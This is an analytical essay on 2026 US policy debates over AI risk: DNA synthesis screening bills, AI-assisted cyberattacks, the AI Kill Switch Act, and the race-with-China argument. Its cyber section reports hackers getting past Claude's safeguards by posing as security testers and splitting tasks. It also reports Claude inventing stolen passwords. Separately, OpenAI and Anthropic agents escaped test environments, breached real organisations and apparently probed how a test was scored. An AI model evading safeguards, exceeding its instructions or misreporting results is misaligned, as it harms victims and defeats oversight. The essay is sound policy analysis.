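Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) had already introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic nucleic acids, or the equipment for making them, to people in the United States, so foreign suppliers with American customers would have to comply. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

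Sellers would have to screen orders against the department's list of sequences and verify their customers' identity and legitimacy. The bill also provides for a shared system that would detect orders split between companies and is designed to protect customers' privacy. Auditors would check compliance and test companies with simulated attacks at random intervals. A company that broke the screening rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, and an individual up to $500,000. Anyone who receives federal funds could buy only from compliant suppliers.

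Other provisions would limit the burden on science. Sellers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, would develop the technical standards, and the department would have to review its rules at least every two years.

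Unlike the letter, the bill as introduced contains no explicit duty to keep records, although audits would be difficult without them. The bill does not mention artificial intelligence, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, presented it as a response to AI when endorsing it, according to Rocco in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*.

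In mid-November 2026, the bill was still before the Senate Commerce Committee. A related House bill had gone to the Committee on Energy and Commerce; PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) dates that bill to 31 August. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in January. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* already proposes a combined bill for early in the next Congress.

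The House passed a weaker bill on 21 July, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). The bill supports voluntary standards, and the House Science Committee commends it in *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* for strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Members who voted for it could claim to have acted on DNA screening without granting the letter's request.

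The White House has gone further than Congress, but only for publicly funded buyers. Under a policy issued on 5 November, recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of the genetic code), using software that NIST has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A recipient that violates it can lose its funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and that a later administration could revise it.

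### Other bills and a British laboratory

OpenAI endorsed three more biology bills on 15 September 2026: the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the Scale Biology Act. A spokesperson said they would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. Judging by their titles, the first two are about collecting biological data and preparing it for AI. Such data could help scientists detect and treat disease. It could also help companies build better biology models, and OpenAI released one, GPT-Rosalind, in April. The security argument therefore supports measures a developer might want anyway for commercial reasons. But OpenAI also accepted a burden on itself in the same announcement by backing a provision of the FRONTIER Act that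 would place independent evaluators inside leading AI companies.

In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will begin by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. In the announcement, which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the government promised £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in resources from OpenAI and Anthropic.

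The companies' share is in kind rather than in cash. OpenAI committed £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic committed up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind offered research collaboration and possible access to its models, but put no figure on its contribution. A credit covers use of the company's own product, so supplying it may cost the company much less than its face value, and it also encourages the laboratory to build its work around that product. The credits are still useful to scientists who would otherwise have to buy access, but the laboratory does not have a budget of £300 million.

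Hindustan Times reports that the laboratory will also try to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the initial work described in the announcement is entirely on detection and treatment. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026) reports that a separate body, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models and received extra money in the same package. It also quotes praise for the laboratory from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and previously advised the Prime Minister on AI.

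### An effective control or another industry's burden

A charitable explanation of the June letter is that the AI companies chose screening because it was the control that would do the most good. Many biosecurity specialists think highly of it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic nucleic acids "an outstanding biotech governance chokepoint". Monrad and colleagues work at Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the 2025 laboratory trial, and one of them signed the letter. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed the Cotton–Klobuchar bill, and *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) called it a first practical step.

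The trial gives this explanation some indirect support. Its participants had a laboratory that others had built and stocked, and most still failed. An attacker would also have to acquire the materials, and screening makes that harder.

It is much less certain that screening would do more good than any other measure, because nobody seems to have compared how much risk it removes with how much model tests or safeguards remove. According to Hindustan Times, RAND's researchers say no single safeguard is enough and list screening alongside limits on access, detection of misuse, and deterrence.

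Even the targets that Monrad and colleagues set for 2030 would leave gaps. They want more than 80% of providers to screen, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to providers that screen, meeting both targets exactly would leave 28% of providers unable to stop a dangerous order. An attacker would look for one of those, which is presumably why Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep attackers from learning which providers are lax.

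The less charitable explanation is that the AI companies warned of a danger from their own products and asked another industry to pay for the defence. Signing the letter committed them to no new spending, whereas safeguards on their models can make their products less useful. Hindustan Times reports that the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked many ordinary biology questions until an update in August cut the false blocks by about 85%. Tighter control of DNA orders could give a company an argument for relaxing such filters. That argument does not appear in the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for mandatory rules on AI developers, so they have not offered screening as a replacement.

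Support from the leading synthesis companies weakens the complaint about burdens. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks had endorsed the Senate bill by 4 February, four months before the letter, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). Executives from Twist, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM later signed the letter. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily and compete with companies that save money by not screening. A universal rule would make those competitors pay for screening too.

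The synthesis companies therefore have an interest of their own, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks for screening policy. Aclid, which also supports the bill, sells screening software and would gain customers from a mandate. Most of the new cost would fall on suppliers that do not screen now. The signatures on the letter do not show what those suppliers think, since a company that opposed the rule would not have signed.

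Even willing companies can struggle to follow a rule if the government doesn't explain it. On 2 October, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers had eleven days left before they had to start catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble anything on a government list. The guidance suppliers expected had not appeared. Screening by function addresses a weakness in list-based screening that AI-designed sequences could exploit, but it requires more judgement from suppliers.

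Academic biologists are the customers in this market, and would face higher prices and delays from screening. Many signed anyway, including David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the evolutionary biologist Jesse Bloom. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium also endorsed the Senate bill. Their support probably depends on the rules staying light for ordinary research, so the bill's faster review for universities matters. The new White House policy is harsher in one way, because a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

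## The cyberattack claim and the evidence for it

People who make the cyberattack argument claim that frontier models let attackers find and exploit security flaws faster, against more targets, and with fewer skilled people. Breaking into a computer network takes only a connection and software, which a model can write, whereas making a pathogen takes physical materials, which is why screening DNA orders may stop some attacks. Since July 2026, many people who make the cyberattack argument have also warned that a model with control of a computer may break into systems that nobody told it to attack.

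Both claims are easier to test than the biological one. Researchers can build an imitation of a company's network and let a model attack it from start to finish, as often as their budget allows. Real intrusions are also common and leave records of who connected to a machine and what they did. But those records belong to the victims and the AI companies, which decide how much to publish.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

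The best-known case of misuse became public on 13 November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September and blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* mistakenly gives the number of organisations breached as at least 30, which was the number targeted.

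The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers and splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The company called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

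That percentage covers only the work done once an attack was under way, not the work of building the framework that the hackers used to direct Claude and connect it to ordinary hacking tools. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people had to do it. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

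On this evidence, Claude saved skilled hackers a great deal of work. Anthropic also warned that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks of this kind, but the campaign doesn't show that, because the hackers were experienced and well resourced.

Outsiders could confirm very little of the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same intruder. He also said the techniques were off-the-shelf and existing tools could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That answers the complaint that Anthropic left defenders without help, but it doesn't let legislators or independent researchers check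 the account.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. She also pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. Anthropic did not publish enough detail to assess this marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond existing tools.

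The link to China also rests largely on Anthropic's word. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and hackers who worked from nine to six and took weekends off. He said there was other evidence he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would choose an American model whose maker could watch them, and suggested they wanted people to notice.

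It is fairly well established that hackers with suspected links to China use AI, but the figure of 80 to 90% comes from Anthropic alone. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* points out that the security firm Volexity had published a report on such hackers, with technical indicators, a month before Anthropic's paper. Volexity was highly confident that the hackers used language models, partly because some of their decisions made no sense.

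### LeCun's charge

After the disclosure, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had made a similar accusation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

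Amodei had already responded to criticism from the administration in October 2025 by saying that Anthropic was committed to American leadership in AI and supported start-ups, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reported that the company did not immediately answer LeCun. But in its account of the campaign, Anthropic said it was publishing to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences.

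LeCun had a point about the evidence, since outsiders could not check it. His claim about the motive has less support. Anthropic did not ask for legislation in its account, and it described misuse of its own closed model, which reflected badly on the company. But the case does help those who argue against open weights. Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off people who are running their own copies.

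In July 2026 Anthropic's proposals on open models included mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), found the cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies. It also thought that sophisticated attackers would obtain advanced capabilities anyway. LeCun was therefore right that Anthropic wanted rules that would bind some open models, though Anthropic also said it supported open models where the risks were limited.

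As a Meta employee, LeCun also had an interest, but his position has been consistent. When the government restricted Anthropic's own models in 2026, he compared the move to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie.

### Attacks on a simulated network

Testers can see everything that happens on a simulated network, or cyber range, so using one avoids the problem of private records. Britain's AI Security Institute uses a range in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In its 2026 tests, a model first completed the attack in three of ten runs, and a later round produced six complete runs out of ten.

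The samples are small. If the true success rate had been 45% in both rounds, a gap of three or more successes between two sets of ten runs would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The fact that any run succeeded is more striking. If every step were equally hard and the model had one try at each, three successes in ten would imply a success rate of about 96% per step. Olvera's argument that a long chain of steps protects against biological attacks is weaker for cyberattacks, since a program can repeat a failed step within seconds and at little cost.

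A cyber range leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Its designers make sure that a route through the network exists, while a well-maintained company network might not have one. A range also usually has no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which matters because AI attacks can be conspicuous. GTG-1002's campaign generated several operations per second at its peak, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

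But real attackers can also choose their victims, an advantage that a cyber range does not reproduce. An attacker who can try hundreds of networks with little effort only has to breach the worst defended. GTG-1002 tried about 30 organisations and got into a handful, which may be enough for a spy.

OpenAI's own assessment is consistent with the range results. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its scale for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI designed the scale and applied it to its own product, so the rating has the same weakness as the self-assessments in biology. The rating has a commercial downside, because OpenAI restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities, but it also advertises the model's power to buyers of security software.

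### The developers' own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident the company called "unprecedented". Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a closed research environment and hacked the platform on their own. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

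The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". OpenAI had therefore told the models to attack something, but not Hugging Face. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to find out how the test was scored. The agents still went well beyond their instructions and got past OpenAI's barriers, even though this is quite different from a system turning against people unprompted.

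Anthropic also had this problem, as OpenAI did. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its own cases at the end of July. Three of its models had broken into real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, in some cases as early as April.

These incidents are strong evidence that leading developers have failed to contain their agents, and that the agents can break into real organisations' systems without a person choosing the target. Tests on simulated ranges could not have shown this. The incidents are also better evidence than the espionage campaign in one respect, because the companies were admitting their own failures and could not blame a foreign government.

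The incidents don't show that agents can cause mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. The public accounts describe unauthorized access to computers, and nobody has attributed a death or a billion-dollar loss to any of these breaches. Breaking into a software platform is also weak evidence that an agent could disable a power grid, which may depend on specialised equipment. The limited damage isn't very reassuring, though, because there is no sign that the agents were trying to cause destruction. The incidents don't establish how much harm a similar group of agents could do if someone directed them to cause it.

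The breaches still changed the argument. Most earlier warnings about AI and hacking were about people misusing a model, and many were forecasts. A developer can address that risk by checking who its customers are and blocking suspicious requests. Those measures do not help when the developer's own test goes wrong, and neither do rules that apply only at release, since one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was not yet on sale. A law that required more testing without requiring secure test environments might even cause more such incidents.

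### From questions to bills

Congress responded to the espionage campaign mainly with letters and a hearing. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "partially autonomous", which was more cautious than Anthropic's wording. Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst wrote to the National Cyber Director on 2 December to urge his office to keep coordinating with Congress (Hassan and Ernst, 2025).

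At the hearing on 17 December, the Republican subcommittee chairman Andy Ogles said, "If we don't get this right, we're screwed", according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. He was milder in his opening statement, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), where he insisted that the aim was not to slow innovation. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, asked in his own statement for the renewal of a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. He also attacked Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Both men saw a foreign adversary as the main danger, so neither called for new duties on American AI developers in his opening statement.

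Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office justified the bill by citing the breach and saying that the Commerce Department had needed to use an export law to shut down Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities.

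The breach gave the sponsors a vivid example, but it did not prompt them to draft the bill. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. Moran had also introduced a bill on incident reporting in late June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system they offer to others, if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop the system, cut off its users and suspend suspicious accounts. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". After such an incident the department could order a slowdown or a shutdown, and a company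 that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. All of these must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents had escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so it might not cover the incident its sponsors cite most often.

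Lieu's description of his bill is also somewhat milder than its text. In an opinion article, *AI already too powerful*, he argues that the government has no options between doing nothing and a shutdown, and that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure". He says his bill would restrict a model first and shut it down only when nothing less would do. The text requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, but a full shutdown is among the first actions it allows. The department must consider a graduated framework when it writes the rules, but it does not have to adopt one.

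A shutdown order to a developer would not reach the copies of an open-weight model that other people already run. The bill leaves it to the department to consider how weights are made available when it updates its definitions. Foreign customers may also dislike depending on a system that Washington can turn off. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to Politico.

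The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with the organisations that AI agents might enter or work for. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced it on 9 September. It would direct NIST to write standards for finding the AI agents on a network, checking who built them, monitoring what they do and revoking their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents. The standards would be guidance for other organisations.

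Rep. Josh Gottheimer said in his office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that AI systems had already hacked organisations "on autopilot, with no person at the wheel". His bill might help a victim notice such an intruder sooner, but it would not improve a developer's test environment. Its supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security and could gain business from the standards. Gottheimer's office said the bill had been introduced, but in mid-September WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* still listed it among those announced but not formally introduced.

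Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also used the incidents, writing to congressional leaders that attacks by groups of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to the country's computer systems. They wanted a vote on their existing bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley also wrote to Altman about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate OpenAI's part in the breach, and called the test that led to it "reckless" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

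Congress faced other pressures that month besides the breaches. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly voiced fears of human extinction, and OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety rules, so it is hard to say how much of the activity in Congress the hacking caused. But House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and the House left for a six-week recess without acting.

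In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before this Congress ends in January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) lists a kill switch among the ideas under discussion, along with mandatory incident reports and independent evaluation, but reports no consensus on which of them could be included in a final law.

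## The argument that regulation would lose the race with China

Opponents of rules like the AI Kill Switch Act can accept that AI is dangerous and still argue that Americans would be less safe if the rules let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes a short version of this argument that David Sacks posted in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks wrote that R1 showed how competitive the race would be, and that Biden's AI order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same, which he said it "obviously" would not.

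The argument assumes that leadership in AI decides national power, that the American lead is small, that regulation would slow developers enough to lose that lead, and that China will not restrain itself. The conclusion depends on all four assumptions. A delay of a few months would hardly matter if the lead were five years, and a rule that delayed developers by a week would not erase even a lead of a few months.

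### What the companies asked for in 2025

The fullest record of how companies use the argument comes from early 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, the plan was meant to sustain "America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. The request drew over 10,000 comments, according to the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025). Just Security reports that they came from publishers, think tanks and civil-liberties groups as well as AI companies.

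The request was based on the assumptions that there was a race and that regulation was a burden, so companies had good reason to present whatever they wanted as a way to beat China. Their submissions are therefore better evidence of what they wanted than of what they believed about China.

OpenAI (2025) told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws. Participants would also get classified intelligence about threats, easier access to government contracts, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

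OpenAI argued that state laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones because states can enforce them more easily against American companies. The point about enforcement is fair, but to support its argument OpenAI cited a count of 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. That count includes bills of every kind, many of which would never pass, and OpenAI did not estimate how much money or time any of them would require from a developer.

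In the same submission, OpenAI presented copyright as a security issue. Authors and publishers were suing AI companies for training models on their work without permission. OpenAI argued that this training was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some unlicensed uses of protected works. It wrote that if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* reports that Google also asked to be allowed to train on copyrighted material.

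OpenAI's argument about fair use had some basis, since American copyright law is unlikely to stop a developer in China from using the same books and articles. But without fair use, American companies might still be able to get the data by paying for it. OpenAI did not say how much licences would cost or how much worse its models would be with less data, so it gave no reason to think that fair use would decide the race. In *OpenAI #11*, the newsletter writer thezvi considered OpenAI's position on fair use defensible and favoured compulsory licences that would pay creators, but objected to the rhetoric about China.

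In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google welcomed the goal of American dominance. According to Abiri, it asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Google also wanted public investment and reforms to meet growing energy demand. In a vaguer passage quoted by Abiri, Amazon said that "technological dynamism and open markets" best serve the country's economic and security interests. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* lists unified federal and state rules, more electricity and stronger chip controls among the companies' wishes, but the combined list doesn't show that Meta or any other company wanted every item.

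Anthropic (2025) used the same language of American dominance to ask for a larger government role. It wanted the Commerce Department to keep its AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, and to build the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It also asked for tighter export controls on chips and better protection of AI laboratories against theft. It was more guarded about mandatory tests than Amodei had been in 2023. It said that developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the means to gather that evidence.

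Some of Anthropic's other requests would have helped its business. It proposed adding 50 gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027 and using AI tools wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video. But after Trump published the plan in July, Anthropic called transparency standards for AI development a crucial next step for "securing American AI leadership". Those standards would also apply to Anthropic, so at least one company used the race with China to argue for a rule that it would have to follow.

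Abiri misses this difference, partly because he cuts a quotation short. He says Anthropic urged officials to eliminate barriers to "rapid AI deployment" and treats this as a request for regulatory relief. The original sentence continues "at the federal agencies" and is about the government's own use of AI.

### The race in the Senate

Senators used the same language at a Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025 called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also said she wanted to beat China. Altman, who testified, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Two weeks later the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the moratorium did not become law.

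In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how such language took hold, using about 15 hours of testimony from six AI oversight hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped short passages from the hearings into themes and found three that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the last theme "AI nationalism".

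Rijul Gupta, head of the AI company DeepMedia and one of the witnesses in the study, warned senators against "adopting the Chinese model approach", by which he meant heavy state regulation. Gupta thought China restrained its developers too much, while Sacks thought it would never restrain them, but both men used China as a reason for the United States to regulate lightly.

Leach's examples show that the theme was present, but the study gives no counts, so it does not show how common the theme was. One person did the coding, and another reader might have sorted the passages differently. Some of the examples have little to do with rivalry between nations, such as Altman's remark that new laws should not stop innovation at smaller companies. The study reports 21 witnesses in one place and 16 in another, so its finding that most came from industry is approximate. Leach's examples also leave out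 Amodei, who testified at one of these hearings and cited China in support of strict standards.

### How small the lead is

Abiri's own evidence, taken from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, supports the claim that the American lead is small. The index compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The American lead there fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. But test scores have a ceiling, so once the leading models get nearly everything right, the gap has to close even if one is still more capable.

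A lead estimated in months is easier to compare with the delay a rule would cause. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the frontier by about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Neither figure measures the overall gap between the United States and China, because Epoch's covers all open models, including some that aren't Chinese, and the institute's covers only two models and one kind of task. A lag calculated from released models would also miss anything an American company had kept private. Still, the estimates agree well enough to suggest a lead of months rather than years.

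Abiri draws the opposite lesson from a small lead, arguing that if rivals can catch up quickly, a country that gives up safety rules for speed gets an advantage it can't keep. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China, yet Chinese models nearly caught up. He attributes this to cheaper computing, openly published models and researchers who move between employers and countries. DeepSeek reportedly spent only $6 million training a model comparable to one from OpenAI, though Abiri accepts that developing it probably cost much more.

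Whether a country that slowed down would lose the race depends largely on why the gap is small. If Chinese developers mostly learn from American models, they could remain a few months behind indefinitely, and slower American progress would slow them too. Abiri cites a paper in which Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward. If Chinese developers could make the same progress alone, they would overtake a country that slowed down. The estimates of the gap in months don't distinguish between these cases.

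### What regulation costs in time

Cruz and OpenAI both assumed that rules would slow developers down. A rule can do this by delaying each release by a fixed period or by slowing the research itself, and the two have very different effects on a lead over China.

If developers used the full 30 days of government access in Trump's June 2026 order, and every American model came out 30 days later, the American lead in released models would shrink by 30 days. The delays would not accumulate as long as developers kept working on the next model during the wait. The 90 days in earlier drafts of the order would have erased three quarters of a four-month lead.

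If the United States and China were otherwise advancing at the same speed, a rule that made American research 10% slower would reduce the American lead by one month every ten months. A four-month lead would be gone in a little over three years. The race argument is therefore stronger against rules that permanently divert researchers or computing power than against a test before release.

Neither OpenAI nor Abiri gives a measured cost or delay from any law on frontier-model safety. OpenAI asserts that state laws would be burdensome, and Abiri argues mostly from other industries. Sacks's example is weak because Biden's order required developers to submit reports but not to wait for permission.

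Abiri's analogies show that regulation can be efficient, but not that it causes no delay. He cites the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That shows a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but a company that needed no approval would not have to wait at all. He also cites a British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision and cut authorisation times by 40%, but that is compared with the regulator's ordinary process, not with having no authorisation requirement. He presents a survey as early evidence from AI regulation, but its questions to investors were about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

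Abiri also gives an example that counts against his argument. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. He concludes that how a government regulates matters more than whether it does. This is plausible, but weaker than his opening claim that the promise of faster innovation through deregulation is false.

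Rules might also drive customers away from American companies without slowing their research. In August 2026 five Democratic senators used the race argument against the Trump administration, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). Their letter cited an export-control directive that had forced Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. They wrote that without consistent policy, businesses would have a reason to move to foreign models, including Chinese ones. They did not object to regulation as such, and one of them, Kirsten Gillibrand, said that companies needed "clear rules".

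Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they cost less and are easier to adapt, which he said the senators had missed. He agreed that unpredictable government made matters worse, but added that China was unpredictable too, since there was already talk of it denying foreigners access to the most advanced models. Neither he nor the senators estimated how many customers had been lost.

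### Whether China restrains itself

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, so Sacks's "obviously not" is wrong if it means that China does not regulate its developers. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Abiri reports that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to delay its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed the assessment, which is longer than Epoch's estimate of open models' lag behind the frontier.

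But ERNIE Bot was an early case, and Abiri says most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork had become standard. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. The government had already dropped a plan for blanket licensing from its draft rules. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, describes China's approach as strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

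The Chinese rules deal mainly with public-facing services and the content they may produce. The rules show that Beijing will delay its own companies to keep political control, but not that it would hold back a model because it could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. A supporter of the race argument can therefore accept Abiri's account of Chinese law and still doubt that China would match American safety rules.

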